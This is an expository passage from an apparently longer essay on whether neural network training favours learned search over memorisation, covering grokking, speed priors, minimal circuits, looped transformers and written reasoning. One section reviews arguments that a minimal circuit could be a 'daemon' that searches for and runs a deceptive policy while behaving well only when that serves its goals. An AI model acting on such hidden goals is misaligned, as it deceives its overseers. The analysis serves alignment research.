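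A direct penalty on description length worked much better than the penalties on large weights. On a task based on a fragment of English, it left the loss 2.0% above the optimum, against 12.6% and 21.0% for the weight penalties. But these results came from a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the better ones. Gradient descent couldn't use the penalty, because description length changes in jumps as the weights change. The single-maze argument therefore assumes a pressure toward short descriptions that ordinary training provides only indirectly, if at all.

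### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training data but learns to answer new examples correctly only long after its training accuracy is nearly perfect. Researchers call this grokking and have studied it mostly in small networks that learn arithmetic, such as the modular addition described earlier. Grokking lets them watch training replace a memorised solution with a general one.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that two circuits, or internal mechanisms, compete inside the network. One memorises and the other generalises. Training minimises

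prediction loss + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

where α sets the strength of weight decay. Once the network's answers are correct, it can still reduce the prediction loss by making them more confident, which usually requires larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with a small weight norm. Shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one keeps the confidence and reduces the penalty, so the efficient circuit gradually takes over. Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

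The memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while the generalising circuit needs no more as the dataset grows. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, much as a stored path becomes longer than a search program when the route reaches 1,260 turns.

Varma and colleagues tested this with transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed a larger parameter norm to reach the same confidence when the dataset was larger, while generalising networks did not. The theory also predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on a small enough part of the data. The experiments confirmed this, and test accuracy dropped sharply at a critical dataset size that did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Near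 that size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with a late rise to only middling accuracy, as one would expect if the memorising and generalising circuits were evenly matched.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) used compression to measure the complexity of neural networks. Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised, but it stayed high in networks trained without regularisation (a penalty such as weight decay).

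The role of weight norm has held up less well. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent might have another bias with a similar effect. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops networks from reducing their loss just by scaling up their outputs. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites networks that learned modular addition without weight decay while their weight norm rose.

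Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also saw the norm rise in networks that learned partly from the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked a similar task. These networks generalised from 20% of the possible examples, below the roughly 25% they would otherwise have needed. The earlier network supplied extra information, so this result doesn't refute the claim that ordinary training has a critical dataset size, but it does show that a falling norm is not essential for generalisation.

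On the other side, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width all grokked at similar norms. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) largely reconcile the two sides in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They held the norm fixed throughout training, at levels above and below the one where grokking normally occurs. The networks still grokked, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. In their main setting, a 10% higher norm roughly doubled that time. So the norm strongly affected when a network generalised, but not whether it did. The effect changed in networks with normalisation layers, which most language models have.

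Speed of learning may matter as much as efficiency. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long transformers took to learn modular division and how long they took to memorise an equal amount of random information. Small networks generalised at once, even when they had room to memorise the data, because memorising would have taken them longer. Larger networks memorised faster, so they memorised first and generalised later. The size at which memorising became faster correlated with, but did not exactly match, the size at which grokking began. If this account is right, no network should consistently memorise first when given enough data, and further experiments supported this.

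*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (Lee and No, 2026) reports a similar order of events on a harder task. Lee and No trained transformers to produce a table of 36 scores for aligning two short DNA strings, followed by four random bits that the networks could only memorise. On large datasets, the networks learned the whole table before the four bits. But learning was fastest at an intermediate dataset size, and further experiments suggested that small datasets contain chance patterns that help networks start to learn a rule.

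Grokking is therefore good evidence that gradient descent can abandon memorised answers for a general procedure, but not that the procedure will be a search. The Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition calculate the answer directly, without comparing candidates. The task studied by So and colleagues comes closer to search, since most entries in the table are the best of three options, but they measured only how quickly and accurately the networks learned it.

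### The information funnel

Humans are weaker evidence than they might seem that selection for compact solutions produces search, because evolution doesn't set the connections in a brain one by one. It selects genomes, which contain instructions for growing brains. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the brain has on the order of a hundred trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify each connection, so it has to produce complex behaviour from relatively compact instructions. If search is a compact way to produce such behaviour, the funnel favours it.

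Gradient descent has no bottleneck like the genome, because it calculates a separate adjustment for every weight. A large network has room for a vast number of special cases, and nothing forces it to derive them from a shorter description. This makes humans a weaker precedent for learned search than they first appear. The genomic bottleneck isn't sufficient for search either, since plants also grow from genomes and don't search.

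Deep learning has milder forms of this pressure. Many architectures apply the same weights at every position in the input, which stops a network from learning a separate rule for each position. A network that is small for its task also has to use its weights efficiently. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a true funnel might appear if a system learned to design network architectures for many problems, because it would have to fit everything it had learned into a single design policy.

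## Penalties on running time

A search procedure may take few bits to write down, but it takes many steps to run. Breadth-first search of a large maze labels thousands of cells that are not on the route, while a network that has stored the route only reads out the next turn. The argument from simplicity counts only bits, and counting steps as well could reverse its conclusion.

Hubinger and colleagues treat a learned optimizer as a network that does some of the optimization at run time, rather than leaving it all to gradient descent. They expect penalties on running time to disfavour learned optimizers, because the network has to repeat its search for every input, whereas training can work out a heuristic once and store it. They expect penalties on description length to favour learned optimizers.

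They also offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, about boolean circuits. A boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates, such as AND and OR, with no loops, so each gate works once per input. Its size is the total number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The conjecture is that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer. (Size measures the total work, while depth is the circuit's version of serial depth.)

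### The speed prior

Whether a time penalty rules out search depends on how many bits a step costs. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, set the best-known price: doubling a program's running time costs as much as adding one bit to its length. The derivation is in Schmidhuber's earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), which starts from a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. The cost of an output x is the smallest value of

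length of p + log₂(running time of p)

over all programs p that produce x. A 100-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps costs 110 bits.

This measure goes with a way of running every program at once, in phases. Phase i gives each program of at most i bits 2^(i − length) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. An output that costs k bits first appears in phase k, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. The speed prior turns the phases into probabilities. The probability of a string that begins with x is

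S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × Sᵢ(x)

where Sᵢ(x) adds up 2^(−length) over the programs whose output begins with x in phase i. An output that costs k bits therefore gets a probability of at most 2^(−k).

*The New AI* (2003), also by Schmidhuber, presents the prior as based on the fastest description of an object rather than the shortest. For programs that could be run in practice, though, length matters far more than speed. For a maze whose route has 1,300 turns, the stored route is about 2,060 bits long, and reading it out in 1,300 steps adds only 10 bits. The 2,000-bit search program from the previous section might need a million steps, which adds 20 bits. Search still has the lower total, at 2,020 bits compared with 2,070. A flat penalty of a hundredth of a bit per step would reverse the result, because the total would then be 12,000 bits for search and 2,073 for the stored route.

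The speed prior is a theoretical benchmark and would be impractical as a training method. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved that Schmidhuber's version cannot be computed in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data. They also showed that it learns to predict any deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time. It remained open whether it also predicts sequences with a random element, so they proposed a variant that does so for a broad class of them.

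### When searching for a program beats storing it

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out how a penalty on running time affects delegation. Suppose a task has a short description, such as "find a program that passes this test", and one good solution is a 1,000-bit program that runs for 2^2000 steps. No computer could run it, but the figure keeps the arithmetic simple. Under the speed prior, the program's penalty is 1,000 bits for its length plus 2,000 for its running time, or 3,000 bits in total.

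The alternative is a short program that tries candidates until one passes the test. There are 2^1000 candidates of the right length, and testing each takes up to 2^2000 steps, so brute-force search takes about 2^3000 steps. If the search program's own length is negligible, its total penalty is also 3,000 bits. The two penalties stay equal as the stored program gets longer, because each extra bit adds one bit to its penalty and also doubles the number of candidates, which doubles the search time and adds one bit to the penalty for searching.

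Other prices break the tie:

| Bits charged when time doubles | Stored program | Brute-force search | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (four times longer costs one bit) | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 | 1,500 | Search |
| 1 (the speed prior) | 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000 | 3,000 | Neither |
| 2 | 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000 | 6,000 | Stored program |

More generally, if the program is L bits long and each doubling of running time adds c bits to a solution's total penalty, the total for search is lower by L(1 − c) bits. The program's running time doesn't affect this difference, because both solutions run it.

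Christiano concludes that when the test is simple, the speed prior is about the weakest reasonable penalty on running time. A weaker penalty leads to an inner search for the solution, and that search has to favour speed more strongly because it must get through many candidates.

Brute force is also the least efficient kind of search. Suppose a cleverer method needs to try only 2^500 candidates. Its total penalty under the speed prior is then 2,500 bits, against 3,000 for the stored program, and the two tie only when each doubling of time adds two bits. The break-even penalty per doubling is the length of the program being searched for divided by the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. Gradient descent itself would do very well on this measure. If a million training steps (about 2^20) could fill in a billion bits of weights, and the task needed all of them, the break-even penalty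 would be about 50 million bits per doubling. So a penalty harsh enough to rule out blind search may do almost nothing against an efficient learning algorithm inside the network.

All of this assumes that the test takes far fewer bits to write down than the solution. That holds for mazes and chess, where the rules are short. It fails for a classifier of photographs, because the test is a large set of labelled examples. A network can't search for a good classifier at run time unless it has the examples, and storing them would normally take more bits than storing the classifier. The assumption does hold if the examples arrive in the input, as happens during in-context learning.

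### Look-up tables at the other extreme

Raising the price of time far enough brings back memorisation. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger notes that a strong enough penalty on circuit depth or running time produces a look-up table, which stores an answer for every input. Different measures of time treat tables very differently, however, and they don't agree about search either:

| What the penalty counts | Table of n answers | Search over k candidates |
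|---|---|---|
| A program's running time | About the time needed to read the input | About k times the time for one candidate |
| Circuit depth | About log₂ n | The depth for one candidate, plus about log₂ k rounds of comparison |
| Circuit size | Grows with n | About k times the gates for one candidate |
| Length plus log₂ of time | Grows with n | A short program, plus log₂ of its running time |

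If only running time is penalised, a lookup table is very hard to beat, because a program can read the input, jump to the right entry and ignore the others. But running time can't serve as a prior by itself, because infinitely many Turing machines (idealised computers) finish within any given time. Their probabilities would not add up to one unless the prior also penalised program length.

A circuit can't skip unused table entries, since every gate works on every input. A table therefore needs an enormous number of gates, even though it can be shallow. For mazes with 900 cells, each either open or blocked, a table would need 2^900 entries, one for each possible maze. It could check all the entries in parallel, which takes about 10 levels of gates, and then combine the results in another 900. Forty rounds of breadth-first search take roughly 160 levels and 180,000 gates, or about twice that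 if the circuit also has to trace the route back. Search therefore needs both fewer gates and fewer levels than the table here. For the conjecture to hold, some heuristic would have to beat the search.

A penalty on depth also has little effect on search that runs in parallel. A circuit that scores a million candidates side by side needs only about 20 more rounds of comparison to find the best. The penalty does affect searches such as breadth-first search, in which each round cannot start until the previous one finishes.

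Even when speed is measured by depth, computing a very simple function is faster than looking it up in a table. One reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* gave the example of a function that returns the last bit of its input, for which a large table is far deeper than necessary. Hubinger replied that few realistic tasks are that easy. The reader also proposed measuring speed in a physical model where signals take longer to cross longer wires. The volume a signal can reach grows with the cube of the time, so a table with a billion entries would need wires on the order of a thousand units long. This measure would discourage giant tables however heavily running time was penalised.

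The effect also depends on whether the penalty counts the average number of steps or the maximum. A network that searches on one input in a hundred adds only a hundredth of the search's steps to its average. If the penalty counts the maximum, one hard input that needs a long search raises it in full, but the network can then run equally long searches on every other input without increasing the penalty. Penalising the average should thus favour the kind of mixture described earlier, with heuristics for common cases and search for rare ones. For example, tables of perfect play for chess positions with few pieces take up many terabytes, while a program that can compute them is tiny. If both storage and time are penalised, the best solution is probably to store the endings that come up often and work out the rest when they arise.

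Strong pressure for speed can produce networks that generalise poorly even when they don't memorise. Hubinger describes a network that learns to predict balls bouncing around in a box. During training, the balls collide only with their close neighbours. The simplest rule handles a collision between any two balls, but the fastest solution never checks distant pairs, so it fails once the balls begin to mix. Speed pressure also favours networks in which a loop is written out a fixed number of times. A maze solver with forty rounds of search built in fails when the exit is sixty steps away. More varied training data would fix both problems, as Hubinger grants, at least when the penalty still leaves room for general rules.

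### Can a minimal circuit search?

The conjecture builds on a narrower question from *Open question* (2018), in which Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an older term for a learned optimizer that has its own goals and behaves well only while doing so serves them. Christiano's intuition was that it could not. If a circuit works out that it should predict well because good predictors survive, a smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning and simply predict well. The 2019 conjecture goes much further than removing such ulterior motives, since it would remove all search, including search for exactly what the designers wanted.

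Christiano expected that a sensible version of the claim would have to exclude problems that have search built into them. A reader of *Open question* agreed and gave the example of a circuit that takes any program as input and outputs a record of the program's first steps. If the input is a planning program, even the smallest such circuit has to carry out the planning.

Hubinger argued for a more natural counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). The post is mainly about deception, but its argument applies to search in general. It considers tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples", where the examples are part of the input. The fastest way to handle a great many such tasks might be to train a classifier on the examples and then run it. Hubinger therefore assumes that, for some set of N tasks, the smallest circuit that scores at least B on average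 first searches for a good policy and then follows it.

The next step merges the N tasks into one. The combined task begins by picking one of the originals at random, each with probability 1/N, together with one of its starting states. From then on the circuit stays in that task, with the usual actions, consequences and rewards. The score of a policy π on the combined task is therefore its average score on the originals:

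V(π) = (V₁(π) + V₂(π) + … + V_N(π)) / N

A circuit scores at least B on the combined task exactly when it averages at least B on the set, so the smallest circuit is the same for both. If the assumption is right, there is a single task whose smallest circuit performs search.

Hubinger worried that the benefits of a speed penalty would not carry over to whatever policy this search finds. A fast search generally finds a policy that is easy to locate, which probably means a simple one, rather than the fastest one. Even if the smallest circuits were safe when they solved a task directly, a small circuit that searched could still find and run a slow, deceptive policy.

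The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out in the comments that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, so it works for any property. If the minimal circuit for a set of tasks has the property on at least one of them, then so does the minimal circuit for the combined task. The converse is trivial, because a single task is also a set of tasks. The proof thus shows that two open questions are equivalent, but leaves both open. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general, and replied that the discussion of search was meant to make the proof's assumptions plausible.

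Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted those assumptions. People use machine learning because they can't write a program that recognises images directly, but that doesn't show that learning is the fastest way to recognise them. If selecting for speed removes every unnecessary computation, it should also remove the search and leave only its result. With several tasks, a circuit could identify the task and apply a stored policy.

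Hubinger had two replies. The first was that a minimal circuit has to be small as well as fast, which counts against a table. A table might be the minimal circuit for a few learning problems, but it grows with each new problem, while one learning algorithm can handle them all. If the algorithm took a million gates and each stored solution took 500, the algorithm would be smaller once there were more than 2,000 problems. The second reply was the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are infinitely many such functions, and it would be surprising if anything were much faster than a method like gradient descent.

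Shah accepted that a table would lose in such cases, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to win, rather than a general search. This seems right wherever the task has enough structure. For example, the lowest point of ax² + bx + c, with a above zero, is at −b/(2a), and using this formula is faster than any search, but there is no such formula for arbitrary convex functions. Hubinger's case is therefore strongest when the problems are numerous and varied, which is also where the argument from varied tasks predicts search.

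Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to the 2018 question. That judgement describes the plausibility of the assumptions better than the proof, for the reason Wentworth gave. It also leaves some hope for time penalties, because the problem arises in the inner search rather than in the selection of small circuits. Christiano suggested that a system that understood the benefits of a safer search method might also use it internally, but it is unclear whether this would work.

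### Double descent

Another objection is that selecting fast networks could produce ones that perform badly on new data, because of a pattern called double descent. As network size increases, performance on new data first improves, then worsens until the network is about large enough to fit all its training data, and then improves again. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger considers what happens if size stands in for running time, since larger networks need more computation. The fastest network that fits the data is then the smallest one that fits it, which is where double descent predicts the worst performance. If so, developers would have a strong reason not to penalise running time, whatever effect the penalty has on search.

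The reply is that these experiments vary the network's width (the number of units in each layer), not its depth. Wider layers involve more arithmetic, but a computer can do most of it in parallel, so networks with the same number of layers take roughly the same time. Hubinger adds that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, which suggests that developers could penalise depth quite heavily without losing much performance. The objection therefore counts against penalties on total computation, such as circuit size, but largely does not apply to penalties on serial time.

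Even for total computation, the inference from double descent to a speed penalty is weak. A large network can run a small algorithm and leave most of its weights unused, so the network's size is a poor guide to how much computation the algorithm needs. Double descent might even favour search. If networks past the peak in test error generalise better because they settle on simpler solutions, then making networks larger increases the pressure for compression, along with any advantage that gives to search.

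Ordinary training does not directly penalise running time. A standard network does the same amount of arithmetic on each pass whether its weights hold a table, a set of rules or a search, so an algorithm with fewer steps has no direct advantage in training. The number of layers does, however, limit how many serial steps the network can perform. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes the related point that a speed prior never acts alone in practice, because training already has a bias towards simplicity.

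The human brain comes closer to a system under time pressure. Hubinger observes that it has vast, readily available memory but carries out serial steps very slowly compared with a computer, which should favour stored responses over long calculations. People rely on habit for most of what they do, but they also plan. A heavy penalty on serial time evidently makes search rarer without eliminating it, at least in a system that can spread its thinking over many seconds.

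## Fixed depth, memory and built-in search

A long computation carries no extra penalty in a standard network, but it takes up steps and memory that the network could have used for something else. In 2022 Ivan Vendrov built on this point to argue that gradient descent does not select for inner search, by which Vendrov meant evaluating several candidates and returning the best.

The argument contrasts how human programmers and gradient descent look for programs. Programmers prefer short code because their time costs more than computer time, and the shortest code is often a search plus a criterion. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Gradient descent is instead given a fixed parallel computation, with perhaps 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory, and looks for the weights that make the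 best use of it.

On that budget, a network that compares 100 candidates in parallel can give each one a million multiply-adds per step and one kilobyte of memory. If it works through them in five successive rounds, each round gets ten steps. A network that goes straight to an answer can use the whole budget for one judgement. So search does better only if many rough judgements produce a better answer than one careful judgement. Search may still have the shorter description, but Vendrov thinks gradient descent selects for short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to offset this disadvantage.

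Using steps for search hurts performance only when the network could use them better. In a random maze it could not, because the walls around a junction reveal almost nothing about which branch leads to the exit. Vendrov therefore makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, where search sacrifices little performance and a bias towards simplicity could make training favour it. The same should hold for an easy task in an oversized network, because the spare capacity has no other use. The argument also does not rule out control in Demski's sense, such as steering by constant correction.

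### General-purpose search

John Wentworth replied that this was an argument against the least efficient kind of search. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones, which Wentworth calls "babble and prune", is only one way to do this.

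People planning a trip to the grocery store, by contrast, narrow their options in steps, each of which rules out a vast number of plans without examining them. Their calendar is tight and there are shops everywhere, so they look for a free slot before choosing a shop. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so they favor a slot at the end of the day and then pick a shop on the way.

The first step of this reasoning is an example of problem relaxation, a general method for producing heuristics by ignoring most of a problem's constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. That solution then serves as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, one can ignore the walls. Suppose a search has reached cell A in 6 steps and cell B in 9, and that without walls the exit would be 14 steps from A and 5 from B. A route through A would then take at least 20 steps and a route through B at least 14, so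 the A* algorithm extends the route through B first. Walls can only make a route longer, so these estimates are never too high, and A* still finds a shortest route while usually examining far fewer cells than breadth-first search.

Heuristics like these depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with little free time should start with the calendar whether they want to buy food, hold a meeting or exercise. Wentworth attributes this to constraints, such as time, money and the laws of physics, that apply to nearly everything a person tries to do. A system can therefore reuse its heuristics for new goals or generate new heuristics by relaxation, and it can store solutions to recurring subproblems.

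Search is also recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different end point. One procedure can handle all of these subproblems if it accepts any start and goal, but not if it is built for a single goal. Wentworth concludes that selection for compactness across varied problems favours one procedure that can take many goals, provided the architecture can express it.

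One reader objected that something still has to go through the options for each subproblem, as a computer does when it lists the shops that are open. Wentworth answered that enumeration is harmless once the subproblem is small. A plan with ten choices and ten options for each has ten billion versions. If the constraints allow the planner to settle one choice at a time, it has to look at only a hundred options.

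### After the definitions are separated

Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, despite the extra computation. Much of the original disagreement was about what counts as search. Vendrov had called human problem-solving "not very search-like" because people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, while Wentworth counts it as search because it works for almost any goal. Neither expects a trained network to rely on brute force.

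Neither definition quite matches the narrow sense of an optimizer. A procedure that solved every subproblem with a formula could count as general-purpose search under Wentworth's definition without comparing options, so showing that a network can pursue many goals doesn't show that it compares options. A chess network that compared moves but could only play to win would be an optimizer without being general-purpose.

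They still disagreed about compactness. Wentworth relies on the volume argument, that training favours policies that leave more parameters free. Vendrov replied that if so many parameters were free, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq argued more convincingly that even if only half the directions in weight space are free, the region is enormous, and that free directions need not line up with individual weights that someone could delete.

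Vendrov accepted the argument from recursion too, but only for recurrent networks, and the standard transformer isn't one.

### Copies of a search step

A feed-forward network needs a separate copy of the search weights for each successive round of a search, while a recurrent network can reuse one copy. In the invented maze example from the discussion of simplicity, one round of search takes 100 weights and the competing rules take 1,200. Search therefore needs fewer weights than the rules in a feed-forward network only if it runs for fewer than 12 rounds, but in a recurrent network it needs 100 weights however many rounds it runs.

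| Rounds of search | Weights, feed-forward | Weights, recurrent | Weights for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 100 | 1,200 |

Search is the more compact solution at any depth in the recurrent network, but only below 12 rounds in the feed-forward network. The recurrent network still has to carry out all forty rounds, because sharing weights reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of computation (*There Is No Free Loop*, 2026). The feed-forward network may not have enough layers for forty rounds. If each round takes two layers, a 50-layer network can complete only 25 rounds.

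Sharing weights also changes how a network learns the step. Gradient descent can't copy a working round from layer 10 to layer 11, so a feed-forward network has to learn each copy separately. *DeepLoop* (2026) explains that in a looped network, the gradient for a shared weight is the sum of the contributions from each time the weight is used. One maze can therefore train the same round forty times. But if the contributions all point the same way, the update can be forty times as large, and it affects all forty rounds at once. *DeepLoop* scales the updates down to keep training stable.

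Transformers fall in between. They apply the same weights at every position in the input, so one copy of a scoring procedure could rate twenty candidates at twenty positions. But a second round of scoring that depends on the results of the first needs another layer with its own weights.

A network can sometimes save rounds by doing more work in parallel. If it finds all routes of length one, then joins them into routes of length two, four, and so on, six rounds of joining are enough to cover 64 steps. But for a maze of 900 cells, it has to keep track of 810,000 pairs of cells instead of 900 labels. Other problems probably have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* cites a 1987 result about planning in Markov decision processes, where actions can have chance outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only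 with the logarithm of the problem's size can't solve this planning problem. The paper infers that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. The result is about how difficulty grows with problem size, so it doesn't determine how many moves ahead any particular network can look.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small ones to add up lists of three-digit numbers and compared them with ordinary transformers. These are the results for 32 numbers:

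| Network | Relative number of weights | Relative computation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 12 | 12 | 100.0% |
| 1 layer | 1 | 1 | 0.0% |
| 1 layer, looped 12 times | 1 | 12 | 99.6% |
| 2 layers | 2 | 2 | 38.8% |
| 2 layers, looped 6 times | 2 | 12 | 99.5% |

The task needs many steps, but evidently few different ones. Addition isn't search, so the experiment supports only the claim that when an algorithm repeats a step, a looped network can learn it with a fraction of the weights.

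Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models with up to about a billion parameters. The looped models predicted text worse than unlooped models that used the same computation, but the gap was much smaller on reasoning tasks than on tasks that need memorised facts, and the looped models sometimes did better on reasoning. *Tying the Loop* (2026) describes a similar finding for Ouro, a looped language model. Looping left the knowledge stored per parameter at about two bits, but preserved or improved the model's ability to combine facts. This is fairly direct evidence that architecture can make a model rely less on stored answers and more on procedures.

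The advantage of looping depends on whether models are compared at equal parameter count or equal computation. *Tying the Loop* reports that a looped model with 770 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion on the same data. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), running three layers twice closed 35% of the gap in prediction loss between a three-layer and a six-layer model. At equal computation, the unlooped model did better. A developer short of memory therefore has more reason to use loops than one short of computing time.

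However, sharing weights does not force a network to repeat the same operation. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow arrows between nodes and report the node reached after eight steps. Each node had only one outgoing arrow, so the network never had to choose a path. A network with eight loops advanced mostly one node per loop on some walks and mostly two on others. A network with only six loops moved at irregular speeds.

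They then froze a six-loop network and trained a small linear layer to adjust its internal state before one extra loop. One version made the loop advance a single node with 99.6% accuracy, up from 48.2% without the adjustment. Another made the same loop advance two nodes with 98.2% accuracy. Further tests suggested that the adjustments select among operations the network has already learned. This is a simple form of the reuse that Wentworth's argument depends on, in which one set of weights does different jobs depending on what it receives. Accuracy fell with repeated use, to 56.3% by the third single-node adjustment in a row.

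More loops can make an answer worse. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists several ways looped models go wrong, including drifting away from a solution and collapsing into shallow computation. Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, describes "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite correct deductions and sometimes undo a finished solution. To prevent this, Liu adds a connection that learns how much of the earlier states to keep and how much of each update to apply. With it, a network with 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudokus and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. A long computation evidently needs reliable memory as well as depth. The score doesn't show whether the network solves the puzzles by elimination, by trial and error, or by a mixture of the two.

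Developers have begun to use loops in large commercial models. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced a 750-billion-parameter looped model in November 2026 but gave no benchmark scores. OpenAI uses loops in part of its Astra model, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

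A factor of two is more than it sounds. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the number of activations at each position and S the length of the text in tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. For 60 layers, 4,096 activations and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width to 8,192 raises it only to 5,160, while running every layer twice raises it to 9,840. The paper equates a doubling with years of growth in ordinary transformers. Even so, two loops allow at most twice as many rounds of search, which is a long way from Liu's thousands.

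### Memory from one step to the next

Hubinger and colleagues expected a network to be more likely to learn search if it could save and recall information. A network with memory can examine one candidate, keep its score, examine the next, and remember only the better of the two. It can continue the search after its first output, so the limit on serial steps is less restrictive. This is one reason researchers have looked for planning in recurrent agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

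The amount of extra depth depends on where the memory feeds back in. In an ordinary transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers between one written token and the next, so a 60-layer model can apply at most 60 layers in a row. A recurrent network of the same depth can also pass information from each token to the next within a layer, which allows a chain of up to about 1,060 steps over 1,000 tokens. If the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next token, the chain can be 60,000 layers long.

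*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with this last kind of feedback. An ordinary model passes only the chosen token back to the bottom layer, but this one passes back activations as well. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while 4,096 activations of 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits. At a billion parameters, the model matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to add such memory, whether or not they want the model to search.

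Models that reason through internal states rather than words may also be able to represent several options at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* reports that in models trained to find paths through graphs, a single internal state represented all the nodes the search had reached, with most weight on those at the outer edge. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) found that on school mathematics problems, a language model's internal steps spread their evidence over three or four lines of reasoning on average. To search, a network must also evaluate the options it represents and use the result to choose among them.

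Memory that lasts beyond a single task removes the limit. Hubinger and colleagues called this hypothetical in 2019, but language-model agents can now store notes for later use. If the notes are activations rather than text, a model can read them, process them further and write them back any number of times.

### Written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning gets extra serial steps without any change to its architecture, because it makes one pass per token. Saunshi and colleagues point out that this is already a kind of loop, with one token of output per round, and prove that a looped model can simulate T steps of written reasoning with T loops. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that internal reasoning, as in a looped model, is better suited to efficient parallel computation, while written reasoning can use randomness to estimate quantities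 that are hard to count exactly.

This weakens Vendrov's argument considerably for models that reason at length. The computation per token is still fixed, but a model can use more computation on an answer by writing down a plan, finding a flaw in it and trying another, which only takes more time. The system as a whole then searches, even if no single pass does. Written reasoning should also reduce the pressure to learn search within a pass, since it is an easier way to get the same result. That pressure would return if developers penalised long reasoning or required immediate answers.

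### Search built around the network

Programmers can also supply the search themselves. In a chess program such as AlphaZero, the network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, while ordinary code builds the tree of possible continuations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this reduces the benefit of learning a search inside the network, because the system already has one.

Their own budget model does not actually imply this. If built-in search adds y bits to every instance, the total becomes

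(P − f(x))/N + x + y

and the best amount of learned search, x, is the same as before. The suggestion needs the two searches to overlap, so that each makes the other less useful. In chess they probably do. The returns to programmed search diminish, as described earlier, so a program that already searches deeply would probably gain little if its network also learned to look ahead. A network playing without programmed search would gain far more from the same ability.

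Programmed search also makes the network less likely to learn search itself. The program may call the network thousands of times for each move, which favours a small network that makes quick judgements.

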